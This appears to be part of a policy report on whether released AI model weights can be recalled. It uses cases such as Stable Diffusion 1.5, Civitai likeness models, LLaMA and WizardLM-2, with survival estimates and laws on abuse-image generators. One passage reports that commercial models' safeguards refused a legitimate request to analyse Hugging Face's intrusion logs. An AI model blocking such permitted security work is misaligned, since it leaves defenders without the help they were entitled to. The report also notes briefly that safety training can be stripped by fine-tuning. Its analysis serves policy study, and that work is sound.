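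Companies that kept their weights private had more control over access. *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, a blog post relaying news reports, describes how Anthropic pulled a release of its Fable model in response to the US government, and how OpenAI planned to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of business customers. The companies could restrict access because customers used the models on the companies' servers. If either company had already published its weights, a government request would have come too late to limit access this way.

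### What follows if nobody can recall the weights

People who agree that public weights cannot be recalled still disagree about what developers and governments should do. The US agency NTIA accepted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that developers lose control of what they publish, but it did not recommend restricting such releases. After receiving 332 public comments, it found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to restrict access if the risk grew.

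Monitoring seems a poor response to an irreversible release, because the weights are already public by the time anyone sees the harm. The NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after developers had built or released the models.

The NTIA's proposal works best if dangerous abilities appear first in models whose weights are private, because officials would have no warning if a public model had the ability first. The NTIA wanted the government to measure how long public models take to catch up with private ones. If a private model shows a dangerous ability and public models are a year behind, officials have about a year to act before anyone releases comparable weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite a 2024 estimate that the lag was between 5 and 22 months, depending on the task, and say it was shrinking. Five months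 is very little time to evaluate a model, agree on a rule and enforce it.

Özcan and colleagues, who work at a Brussels think tank, draw a stricter conclusion from the same facts. They write that open-weight models come with "no undo button" and propose tiers of access, in which a developer must show that a model's risks are manageable before releasing it more widely. They also argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is no proof of safety, since models are becoming more capable. Their survey shows a weakness in any voluntary version of this plan. One company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release, so the most cautious developer gives up the benefits of openness without preventing the harm.

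The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, accepts in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that nobody can roll back a release, but argues that ending downloads can still slow the model's spread. It also suggests replacing the withdrawn model with a safer one, so that people stop using the old one sooner.

Whether replacement works depends on what users wanted from the old model. Llama 2 gave ordinary users an official alternative to a leaked model. Stable Diffusion 2 was safer than version 1.5, but many people stayed with 1.5 because the filtering had removed something they wanted. Replacement can move many ordinary users to the new model, and software that depends on the old one may then disappear too. It is much less effective with people who want the specific ability that the developer removed.

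The institute puts more weight on measures taken before release. Its researchers report that people can undo safety training within minutes, using a few dozen examples. In joint work with EleutherAI, a research group, and the University of Oxford, they found that removing harmful material from the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting such attempts as protections added afterwards. The effects of filtering also remain in every copy of a model, as they did with Stable Diffusion 2. The institute does not claim that measures before release guarantee safety, and it still lists keeping the weights of high-risk models private as a strong defence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes many unsolved problems. Staff from both the institute and Hugging Face helped write it, so the division between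 regulators and defenders of openness is less sharp than the public debate suggests.

Defenders of open release generally ask how much a particular model adds to what people can already do, which the NTIA calls marginal risk, rather than claim that weights can be recalled. If a release adds almost nothing, they argue, its permanence matters little. The user who demanded an example of a concrete harm unique to GPT-4chan was making a simple version of this argument. Its weakness is that someone has to estimate the added risk before release, and a mistake is harder to correct than with a model kept on the developer's servers.

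The NTIA also lists benefits of releasing weights: privacy, wider participation in research and less concentrated control over AI. Some of these depend on released weights being hard to withdraw, which is also what worries critics. For example, a hospital or research group that has downloaded a model can keep using it after the developer loses interest.

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, and it tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the logs. Their safeguards blocked the requests, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with public weights (SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026)). Public weights can therefore help defenders when a provider's safeguards block legitimate security work, although a commercial provider could also help by giving trusted security teams a version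 with fewer restrictions.

At about that time, the US government was considering a ban on open-weight AI, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). Such a ban could prevent new American releases, but it would not remove earlier models from people's computers or bind developers in other countries. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) reports that China in particular has embraced open weights. Meta was also publishing weights again by September 2026, when it released a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence (Willison, 2026).

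### What a European order could reach

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it, a power that these policy proposals mostly lack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce such measures with fines.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are products built with models. Withdrawal aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall aims to get the system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. A provider that keeps a model on its own servers can do all of this by refusing requests from the EU. If the weights are public, the provider can delete its download page and shut down any service it runs, but it cannot get the files back or disable them.

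The provider could also ask hosts to remove copies, as Meta did in 2023, but its legal position would depend on the licence. Meta had offered LLaMA under restrictive terms, so it could argue that people sharing it had no permission. Meta was still using such rights in 2026, when a free-software project removed altered Llama models from the repositories it controlled after a legal notice from the company, according to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*. The copies of WizardLM-2 carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which OpenAI also chose for its 2025 models. This licence, like that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, gives users lasting permission to copy and share, and a recall order to the developer would not cancel that permission. For models under such licences, the provider would have to rely on the hosts' own rules or on other laws that bind the hosts directly.

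An order to the original provider would not automatically bind someone who had re-uploaded the files or published an altered version. The authorities might be able to treat some of these people as providers too, but would first have to identify them. Torrents and private copies would be even harder for the Commission to act against, unless a separate law makes it illegal to possess the model.

Modest hardware requirements make released weights harder to withdraw. OpenAI designed its larger 2025 model to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one can run on a machine with 16 gigabytes. Someone who has downloaded the smaller model can run it at home without further contact with OpenAI, a host or a cloud company.

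The Commission would also almost always be acting after the first copies of a model had been made. It would have to learn of a serious risk, gather evidence and deal with the provider before it could enforce a withdrawal, and people copied WizardLM-2 within hours. It could still make a dangerous model harder for newcomers to find if the large hosts cooperated. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models acknowledges that public weights are hard to monitor and encourages developers to put their effort into safeguards and documentation before release.

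## What the cases show about surviving copies, public access and use

In every case so far, somebody kept a copy. The cases differ more in how easily the public could get a copy after the withdrawal. They offer very little evidence on whether withdrawal reduced harm. The table compares six withdrawals. For LLaMA, the time in public runs from the leak to Meta's takedown notice.

| Model | Size | Time in public | Who withdrew it | Surviving copies | Change in access | Evidence on use |
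|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNude (2019) | 2.1 GB | Four days | Its maker | Working copies within a week | Newcomers had to find a cracked copy or a rebuilt tool | A Telegram bot probably ran a version of it |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 4.27 GB | 22 months | Runway, its publisher | On the same site from the day of the deletion | The old address failed; mirrors replaced it | Offenders' most popular base model in late 2024 |
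| Civitai likeness models (2022 to 2025) | Small adapter files | Up to two and a half years | Civitai, their host | Over 5,000 of at least 50,000 found again | An ordinary search by name no longer found them | People still shared links to deleted models in 2026 |
| GPT-4chan (2022) | 24 GB | Probably under three weeks | Hugging Face, its host | A full copy, later on the same host | Users had to find another address | No measurements |
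| LLaMA (2023) | 14 to 130 GB each | About 17 days | Meta, through GitHub | A torrent | An official successor arrived within four months | No measurements |
| WizardLM-2 (2024) | 14 and 282 GB | Hours | Microsoft's researchers | Re-uploads within days | Re-uploads and commercial services replaced it | Downloads continued; no recorded harm |

Copies survived in all six cases, but every model was popular or notorious, so these cases are not enough to conclude that copies of withdrawn models always survive.

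### From downloads to surviving copies

The formula for the chance that every copy disappears can be adapted to re-sharing. If each of N holders independently has probability p of keeping a file and sharing it again, the chance that nobody does so is (1 − p)ᴺ, and the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a developer gives unreleased weights to 20 trusted people, each with a 1 per cent chance of keeping and re-sharing them, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. If 1,000 strangers download a model and each is ten times less likely to re-share it (p = 0.001), the chance that at least one does so rises to about 63 per cent, because there are fifty times as many holders. With 30,000 downloads at the same p, the chance that nobody re-shares the file is about one in ten trillion.

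The chance that the file survives depends mostly on N times p, the expected number of people who re-share it. That number is 0.2 for the trusted recipients, 1 for the thousand strangers and 30 for the last example. Above about 5, the file is almost certain to survive.

### Working backwards from Civitai

These values of p are guesses, but figures for Civitai's likeness models allow a rough check. Hawkins and colleagues counted an average of about 430 downloads per model, and 404 Media found about 10 per cent of the deleted models on another site. Setting 1 − (1 − p)⁴³⁰ equal to 0.1 gives a p of roughly 0.00025, or one re-sharer for every 4,000 or so downloads. If this estimate is right, a model would have an even chance of reappearing after about 2,800 downloads and a 99 per cent chance after 18,000 to 19,000.

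This figure is a poor guide to what will happen to another model, partly because downloads vary widely around the average of 430. In Wagner and Cetinic's list of the most popular adapters of all kinds on Civitai in January 2025, the first had 594,253 downloads and the thirtieth had 150,484. Once a model is almost certain to survive, further downloads hardly change its chances, so a few very popular models can raise the average without raising the recovery rate much. Suppose a tenth of the likeness models had 4,000 downloads each and the rest had 33. The average would still be about 430, but a 10 per cent recovery rate would then imply a p of about 0.0005, twice as high as if every model had 430 downloads.

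The formula also assumes that each holder decides alone, but many of the re-uploads came from an organised effort. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied 23,947 image models that their makers advertised for purposes that large model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content. It traced 3,820 re-uploaded files to 424 accounts, an average of nine each. Two collections held the same 9,982 files. If archivists had saved a random tenth of Civitai's likeness models in bulk, the recovery rate would have been 10 per cent no matter how often people had downloaded each one. The formula would still have given a p of 0.00025, but that number would have been meaningless.

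The value of p also changes over time, because news of a removal gives people a reason to copy. The busiest month in Wang and colleagues' data was April 2025. One archive held 62 per cent of the models added to the sites that month, and most of those arrived on 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. The new rules seem the best explanation for the copying, though the timing doesn't prove that they caused it.

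An objection can have a similar effect. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes how an artist complained to Civitai about models that imitated the artist's style. Civitai kept the models up, announced a contest for the best one, and told the artist that the style was now among the most copied and downloaded on the site. Civitai also made it easier to keep private copies. In April 2024 it advertised a storage feature with the promise that "even if your favorite resource is deleted from Civitai you retain access."

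404 Media could count only public copies, so the calculation excludes private ones. The chance that a downloader still has a likeness model is therefore much higher than one in 4,000, and the 10 per cent is a better measure of public access than of whether copies survive.

### Famous models and forgotten ones

Popularity helps a withdrawn model survive and also makes journalists and researchers more likely to investigate the withdrawal. The best-known cases therefore make survival look more common than it is.

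Suppose developers withdraw 1,000 models, of which ten had 100,000 downloads each and the other 990 had 50 each. If p, the chance that any one download leads to the model's reappearance, is 0.00025, all ten famous models would almost certainly reappear, but only about 12 of the obscure ones would. A journalist who investigated only the famous models would find that all ten had survived, even though only about 22 of the 1,000, or 2 per cent, had.

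A successful withdrawal also leaves little to report, since there is no re-upload to link to and nobody complaining that the model is still available. The Civitai case is least affected by this problem because Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models included obscure ones as well as famous ones. It also has by far the lowest recovery rate in the table, as expected if famous models are more likely to survive.

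Two more recent studies report what share of archived models the original host had removed, not what share of removed models survived. Wang and colleagues found 8,318 models in an archive. Civitai had removed 997 of them (11.99 per cent), but people could still get them through the archive. That percentage is close to 404 Media's result, but it is not a share of all the models Civitai had removed. Cui and colleagues looked at the explicit models that people on an anonymous message board shared through one archive in early 2026. The original host had deleted 63.0 per cent of them at least once, and all of those were still available to download.

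Neither count could include a model that had vanished completely, so both percentages would be the same however many models had disappeared. Cui and colleagues conclude that removing a harmful model from the internet is difficult in practice. Their evidence shows this for hundreds of models that people wanted enough to share, but not how often removal fails.

A fairer test, which nobody seems to have done, would start with a list of removed models, both famous and obscure, and search for copies of each one. The 95 repositories that became inaccessible during a 2024 study of Hugging Face might be a good starting point, after excluding those that had only been renamed.

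The evidence that copies survive is therefore very strong for popular models, but for a model with a few dozen downloads the claim is closer to a guess. Most such models may well stop being publicly available, though one of the few people who had the file could still upload it again years later.

### What withdrawal did to access

None of the withdrawals in the table ended public access, but several made the model harder to get. How much harder depended on what had made it easy to get before.

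Withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 mainly broke a default address built into other people's software. Once programmers switched to a mirror's address, their users didn't need to know that anything had happened. A broken default can still have a lasting effect if programmers switch to a newer model instead. Beginners usually start with whatever model a program offers, so the old one would then lose users who had never decided to give it up.

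The likeness models lost their names, which made more difference. Wang and colleagues examined 942 collections of re-uploaded files and found that 62 per cent had no description and another 18 per cent had an empty one. Missing descriptions help archivists avoid moderators, but they also hide the files from newcomers. The archivists' index helped newcomers find the files, but moderators could read it too.

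Much less had changed for people already in touch with a community of users. On the message board that Cui and colleagues studied, 98.7 per cent of the explicit models people shared came through a single archive, and anyone who followed a link from the board did not need to search. The loss of names therefore mostly affected curious people without contacts, and it did little to stop those already making these images.

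Some services made models more convenient to use than they had been before. Wang and colleagues found two commercial services that offered 3,930 of the models in their study, and matched 1,517 of these to entries in the archive. Customers could use a model without downloading it or owning a powerful computer. The operator can end this access at any time, but while it lasts, it can more than make up for the inconvenience of a withdrawal.

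Nobody has asked people of ordinary skill to look for a withdrawn model and recorded how many found it or how long they took. Such a test would raise ethical problems for likeness models, but researchers could easily run one with a harmless model such as Mage-Flow.

### Why the effect on use is unknown

The Telegram bot and the offenders' continued use of Stable Diffusion 1.5 show that harm went on after withdrawal, but not how much of it depended on surviving copies. Finding that out would require knowing how much harm there would have been if every copy had vanished but all the newer tools had still arrived.

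Suppose people make 400 fake images a month with surviving copies of a withdrawn model. If they would otherwise have made 300 of those with another tool, deleting every copy would have prevented only 100. No study of these cases has measured how many people would have switched tools, and hardly any have measured how many images came from surviving copies.

Newer tools arrived quickly, and many were unrelated to the withdrawn models. Ding and colleagues describe how people on the social network X used xAI's chatbot Grok to make thousands of sexualised images of women and girls in December 2025. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok produced 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children. Grok runs on xAI's servers, so these users did not need a surviving copy of a withdrawn model.

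Still, the message-board study suggests that surviving likeness models may contribute to the abuse of well-known women. Stable Diffusion XL accounted for 36.4 per cent of the wholly synthetic images of celebrities, but only 18.2 per cent of those of other people. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to adapters made to depict particular celebrities, many of which work only with that base model. But celebrities were the targets of only 44 per cent of the fakes, and users did not need a likeness model to make the rest.

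The most careful attempt to measure the effects of a shutdown concerns websites rather than models. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied the effects of two events in spring 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed a bill against sharing intimate images without consent, and a week later one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed. The researchers followed three other forums for 48 weeks to find out whether people there posted more or fewer deepfakes than they would have without these events.

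To estimate that, they used a method called synthetic control. For each forum, they combined the sections devoted to other kinds of pornography into a weighted average that closely followed the deepfake section before the events. They treated this average as a forecast of what would have happened in the deepfake section without those events. On one forum, people posted 737 more deepfakes a week than forecast. On another, there were 103 more posts of AI-generated content a week than forecast. On the third, a board where people ask others to make sexual images, there were 3,294 more posts a week than forecast. Two other sections showed no significant change.

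These results make it hard to believe that the shutdown reduced the total, but they do not show that it caused the increase. On the first forum the rise began in March, before either event, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that they cannot separate the bill's effect from that of the closure or of new British rules that took effect that month. The effect of better AI tools would also look like an effect of the shutdown, because such tools would increase posts in a deepfake section without affecting other kinds of pornography, and the forecast would miss them. Civitai's ban fell within the same period, and activity on these forums rose while the site was removing its likeness models, but we can infer little from that about whether the ban worked.

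The Civitai models may allow a better test, because some reappeared in public and most apparently did not. Researchers could compare the number of new sexual fakes of the people depicted in each group before and after the ban. Newer tools would affect both groups, so if fakes became rarer only for people whose models had disappeared, surviving copies would probably explain the difference. The researchers would have to match people by fame, since archivists probably saved models of the most famous women first. Cui and colleagues identified about 2,700 celebrities in 41 days of posts, so there may be enough data to try.

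### Retracted datasets, a better-measured record

Academic papers usually name the data they use, so one can count how often researchers keep using a dataset after its creators withdraw it. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of pictures for recognising faces or people. The creators of two of them had withdrawn their data in 2019 after criticism. These were MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's collection of celebrity faces, and DukeMTMC, a collection of images from eight surveillance cameras that recorded people on Duke University's campus without their consent.

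Peng and colleagues checked about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset or its derivatives. In papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, which suggests more than 600 uses that year across all the citing papers. The researchers regard their counts as minimums, and they conclude that retraction had "a limited effect".

Complete copies of MS-Celeb-1M were still available, but Peng and colleagues could not find the original DukeMTMC anywhere. By that measure, the withdrawal of DukeMTMC had worked better than any other in the table. Yet researchers used DukeMTMC more than MS-Celeb-1M, because other people had made new datasets from its pictures and two of these were still available. *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020) reports an earlier count of more than 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after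 its retraction, 116 of them through derived datasets. Deleting every copy of an original may therefore achieve very little if people mostly use what others have made from it. Hobbyists' versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 likewise work without Runway's files.

Peng and colleagues also blame how the creators handled the withdrawals. A retraction can make data unavailable and tell people not to use it, but these retractions did neither well. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not through any official channel. A researcher who already had the files could easily have missed the ethical objection. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 were in much the same position after Runway described a "planned deprecation".

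Use may have declined since then. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, found only four software projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with the 21 that Peng and colleagues had found. They conclude that use of withdrawn datasets is decreasing. But they relied on a web search after GitHub's search turned up nothing useful, so they may have missed some projects. They also found that 6 of 116 popular projects that named their data were using withdrawn datasets.

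A few famous cases can be misleading, as citations of retracted scientific papers show. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of a random sample of 397 retracted papers were cited at least once in works published a year or more after the retraction. The average was 5.6 such citations, but the median was one, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210. Anyone who studied only that paper would conclude that retraction has no effect. Most of the others received very few late citations, although some might have received few even without a retraction.

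The dataset record is better than anything available for models, but Peng and colleagues do not estimate how many papers would have used the datasets if the creators had left them up, so the retractions may have prevented some use. Academics also have reasons to respect a withdrawal, because they sign their work, care about their reputations, and submit to conferences that can refuse papers using withdrawn data. If hundreds of papers used such data anyway, a withdrawal notice is unlikely to persuade someone who makes abusive images in private, and only losing access would make much difference to that person.

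### Whether withdrawal is still worthwhile

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), an audit of an earlier and smaller LAION dataset, calls retraction "the path of least resistance" and often a step backwards, because it does little about the underlying problems and makes the data harder for other researchers to examine. It recommends a more restrictive licence instead. But people ignore licences too. MS-Celeb-1M's licence allowed only non-commercial research, yet only 3 of the 21 projects that published models trained on it passed that restriction on. A licence at least preserves access for researchers who follow the rules, but neither a licence nor withdrawal does much to stop someone who already has the files and is willing to use them without permission.

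Withdrawing a widely used dataset seriously harms research. The harm is smaller when a host withdraws a model of one woman's likeness, because few people need to study it and the host could share it privately with those who do.

Because copies survive, Cui and colleagues want sites to concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication rather than deleting them later. Prevention has a big advantage, since each download before a withdrawal makes the file more likely to survive. The rough Civitai value of p implies that a model withdrawn after 100 downloads would have about a 2 per cent chance of reappearing in public, compared with 92 per cent after 10,000. But the same numbers also support deleting quickly, and prevention does nothing about models that are already public. For those, Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share identifiers of the models they remove.

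*Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers make and use datasets, describes keeping control of a dataset after an open release as "nearly impossible". Wagner and Cetinic similarly hold that released models "cannot be fully recalled". 404 Media, however, called Civitai's ban a "major blow" to the people making non-consensual pornography. These statements are compatible because a recall is complete only if no copies remain, whereas a ban can prevent enough harm to be worthwhile even while thousands of copies survive.

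The ban may have done most of what a woman could have hoped for when her likeness model disappeared from Civitai and never resurfaced in public, even if its maker still has a copy. It did much less for women whose models are in the archive.

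## Where the comparison with hazardous weights may fail

No developer is known to have withdrawn public weights because they could help someone cause mass harm. Predictions of how such a withdrawal would go therefore rest on withdrawals of image generators and a few language models. These models differ from hazardous weights in ways that could affect whether copies would last and how much it would matter if they did.

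| Difference from the image models | Are lasting copies less likely? | Do lasting copies matter more or less? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger files and costlier hardware | Slightly | Less, until hardware gets cheaper |
| Fewer people who want the model | Public copies yes, private ones hardly | More, if the keepers are dangerous |
| Laws against possession | Probably, for public copies | Less, if police can act early |
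| Withdrawal within hours | Somewhat, for large or obscure models | No change |
| Slower ageing | No | More |
| One catastrophe instead of many abuses | No | More |
| Filtered or tamper-resistant weights | No | Less, if the protection holds |

### Size and hardware

Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up 2 to 4 gigabytes and runs on a home computer. Some language models can also run at home, including the smaller of OpenAI's 2025 models, at 14 gigabytes. Others are far larger. Özcan and colleagues found that among the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025, some were about 400 times larger than others.

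The largest open-weight models of 2025 had about a trillion weights. At one byte per weight, such a model takes up a terabyte, over 230 times the size of the full Stable Diffusion 1.5 file. Downloading it over a 100-megabit home connection would take about 22 hours. Storing each weight in 4 bits would halve the file to 500 gigabytes and the download to 11 hours, usually with some loss of quality. Developers increasingly do this before release. OpenAI's larger 2025 open-weight model has about 117 billion weights, which would take up 234 gigabytes at two bytes each, but OpenAI published most of them at about 4 bits, which reduced the total to 65 gigabytes.

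A trillion-weight model that takes up a terabyte still fits on a portable drive, so size alone will not stop a determined person from keeping a copy. Size matters more for public sharing. If 10,000 people download Stable Diffusion 1.5 from a mirror, the mirror has to send out about 43 terabytes. For the trillion-weight model, it would have to send out 10,000 terabytes, which few hobbyists could pay for. A large host could afford it, and a torrent would spread the load among the users.

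Running such a model is harder than storing it. Eight data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold the 500-gigabyte version but not the full terabyte. The chips alone would cost about $200,000, based on Solaiman and colleagues' calculation for Llama 3.1 405B. Renting them instead, at an assumed $3 per chip-hour, would cost $24 an hour, or about $4,000 for a week of continuous use. That would deter most of the people who make fake nudes at home, but a criminal group with some money could easily afford it.

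Many large models also use only some of their weights at each step. OpenAI's larger model uses about 5 billion of its 117 billion weights for each piece of text it produces. This reduces the computation, but the computer still has to store all the weights.

A user who rents chips has to go through a company that could check who its customers are. The UK AI Security Institute lists such checks among the ways to manage open-weight models, though it discusses them as a tool for developers. A rental company would also have to find out what its customers were running, and a customer could lie.

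Hardware costs limit who can run a model more than they limit whether copies of it survive, and that limit is temporary. Someone who cannot afford to run a model in 2026 can keep the file until better hardware is cheap.

### Who would keep the files

Thousands of hobbyists kept the image models available. They wanted to make pictures, keep their software running or preserve a collection, and many were happy to share. Far fewer people want a model that helps with biological weapons, and they have little reason to advertise it.

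Suppose 200 people download a specialised model of this kind, and each has a 1 in 4,000 chance of re-sharing it publicly (roughly the rate implied by the Civitai case) and a 1 in 20 chance of keeping a private copy. The chance that the model reappears in public is about 5 per cent. But on average ten people keep a copy, and the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 28,500. A withdrawal could therefore end almost all public access while some of the people who wanted the model most still have it.

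People who keep models privately can also supply others without a public archive or thousands of hobbyists to support them. In its May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the UK government states that offenders adapt models to make child sexual abuse material and sell these models to other offenders at a significant profit. It also mentions an anonymous web page, found by the Internet Watch Foundation, with links to adapted models that imitated 128 named victims.

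The first hazardous weights might, however, belong to a popular general-purpose model that most people use to write code or summarise documents, and probably not to a specialised model with 200 users. Five of the ten models on the list that Özcan and colleagues examined were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. If one of them turned out to be dangerous, ordinary users would have the same reasons to keep it that people had to keep Stable Diffusion 1.5.

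They would also have made their own versions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions without safeguards appeared after OpenAI released its 2025 models. Most people who download these versions probably have no violent plans, but their demand keeps the files available to anyone who does.

Some hobbyists would delete a model if they believed it could help kill large numbers of people. The image cases give little idea how many, because Runway gave users no safety reason to delete Stable Diffusion 1.5, and DeepNude's makers were asking people who had just paid for the program. A credible public warning might work better, but dangerous people would also learn from it which file to look for.

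### Laws against possession

Most of the withdrawals were voluntary, and people could generally keep their copies without breaking the law. That is starting to change for one kind of model.

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator". The term means a thing made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images or help create them. A "thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so the definition seems to cover weights. It probably also covers adapters, which cannot make a picture without a base model, because the act also mentions "facilitating" the creation of images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

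A person has a defence if someone sent them the generator without being asked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Further defences cover criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to the government's factsheet, the act also lets a minister permit suitable organisations to possess such models for testing.

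A host that stores a user's file does not commit the offence if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly after finding out. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have had to respond faster to some of the complaints it received, if they had concerned models of this kind. A host would not have to search for copies, so it could comply with this law by removing only what outsiders report, even while similar files stayed up.

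Before the act, British law already banned making, possessing or sharing the images themselves, but the factsheet describes the adapted models as "not currently illegal". The ban on the models did not start when the act passed. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, most provisions begin on a date that a minister chooses, and the official text still marked section 72 as "prospective", or not in force, on 25 August 2026.

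Most other laws do not cover possession. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers people who make, adapt or supply nudification tools, but not people who only possess them. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) introduces police guidance on those offences, published on 15 October.

The European Union has banned some AI systems that generate CSAM since 2 December 2026. According to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that take reports of such material, the ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It covers other systems if they foreseeably and repeatably produce such material without significant technical changes and their provider has not added adequate safeguards. The EU also bans intentionally using an AI system to make CSAM. None of these rules makes it an offence simply to keep a model file.

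A separate EU directive would make it a crime to design, adapt, distribute or supply AI systems built to generate CSAM. The IWF (2026) says it would also ban possession of manuals and AI-generated abuse images, but does not mention possession of the systems. Negotiators agreed on the directive in June 2026. In December, INHOPE reported that it still needed formal adoption and that each country would then have to write it into national law.

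Australia's proposed *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025*, introduced in July of that year, would go further by making it an offence to download or access such technology as well as to supply it. In the United States, prosecutors can at least charge people over the images. *Jury Convicts Springfield Man of Receiving Child Pornography* (2026), a press release from a US attorney's office in Missouri, reports the June 2026 conviction of a man who had used AI to make obscene images of children. Both counts concerned images, not his possession of the AI tool.

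Nobody has published evidence that any of these laws has reduced the number of models in circulation or the harm done with them. Most are too new, or not yet in force. Their effect will be hard to measure even later, because the harm was already growing quickly before them. The IWF's *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) counts 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that its analysts judged to show realistic child sexual abuse in 2025. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If a law only slowed this growth, the count would still rise. The count also depends on what people report and how hard analysts look.

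The older ban on abuse images gives some idea of what a possession offence can do. According to the factsheet, the IWF confirmed 311,610 reports in 2025 as child sexual abuse material or as linked to it, 7 per cent more than the year before. Decades of criminal law have not removed every copy, although there might have been far more without it. But large sites try to block known abuse images, whereas Hugging Face openly hosted a mirror of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A possession offence might therefore do more to end public access than to eliminate private copies.

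It could also help police find those private copies. British border officers can scan a device for known abuse files in about 15 seconds, and officers could look for known weights in a similar way. Like that scan, a check for exact matches would miss new or altered files.

Extending these offences to hazardous weights would raise a problem of definition. The British offence depends on what someone made or adapted a model for. The factsheet says that it targets offenders who adapt models, not AI developers, so it does not make an ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 illegal. A similar test would not cover a general-purpose language model that could help with a biological weapon but was not made or adapted for that purpose. The second part of the EU ban is closer to what would be needed because it depends on what a system foreseeably produces, but it applies to providers, not to people who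 keep a copy.

A legislature could instead name particular models and identify them by hash. If millions of people had already downloaded one, the law would turn them all into potential offenders, and they would need time to delete it. Few of them would pose any danger, and five years in prison is unlikely to deter anyone who is planning mass murder. The offence would be more useful as a reason for police to arrest that person before an attack.

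### Withdrawal within hours

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was public for 22 months before Runway deleted it. A developer that released hazardous weights might delete them much faster, and each hour of delay would give people more time to download them.

Suppose people download a new model 1,000 times an hour, and one download in 4,000 leads to a public re-upload. The chance that the model reappears is 22 per cent if the developer withdraws it after one hour, 78 per cent after six hours, and nearly 100 per cent after a day. These figures are probably too low for a well-known model, because the first people to download it include those who convert models, run mirrors or offer models to paying customers, and they are much more likely than average to share it. WizardLM-2 was public for only a few hours, and people still re-uploaded it.

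Large files give a publisher more time to withdraw a model before home users finish downloading it. A terabyte would take at least 22 hours to download on a 100-megabit home connection, but a server with a 10-gigabit connection could download it in about 13 minutes. Withdrawing the model after an hour would therefore stop nearly all home users but hardly any well-equipped ones.

The developer also has to know that something is wrong. Microsoft acted within hours because its researchers realised they had skipped a test, an error someone can catch with a checklist. Dangerous abilities are harder to spot. OpenAI released its 2025 models 25 days after announcing that it needed time for further tests, and outside researchers would need time too. Özcan and colleagues warn that, without evaluation in advance, people may learn that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has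 misused it.

A fast withdrawal is therefore most useful for correcting a mistake, such as publishing the wrong file. A developer who wants to be able to stop a model after discovering a new danger would do better to limit who can download it at first. The UK AI Security Institute lists staged release, which OpenAI used for GPT-2, among the possible measures. In their opinion piece, Özcan and colleagues suggest that some weights might in future go only to verified users for approved purposes. If there were only a few dozen known recipients, the developer could ask each one to delete the file, with some chance of success. But most researchers and small companies would have to wait for the weights, or would never get them.

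### Old models and slow defences

Image models lose users as better ones appear, even if nobody withdraws them. But a model that can guide someone through the steps of an attack can still do so after most people have switched to a newer one. It becomes less dangerous when defences improve, which can take much longer than the next model takes to arrive.

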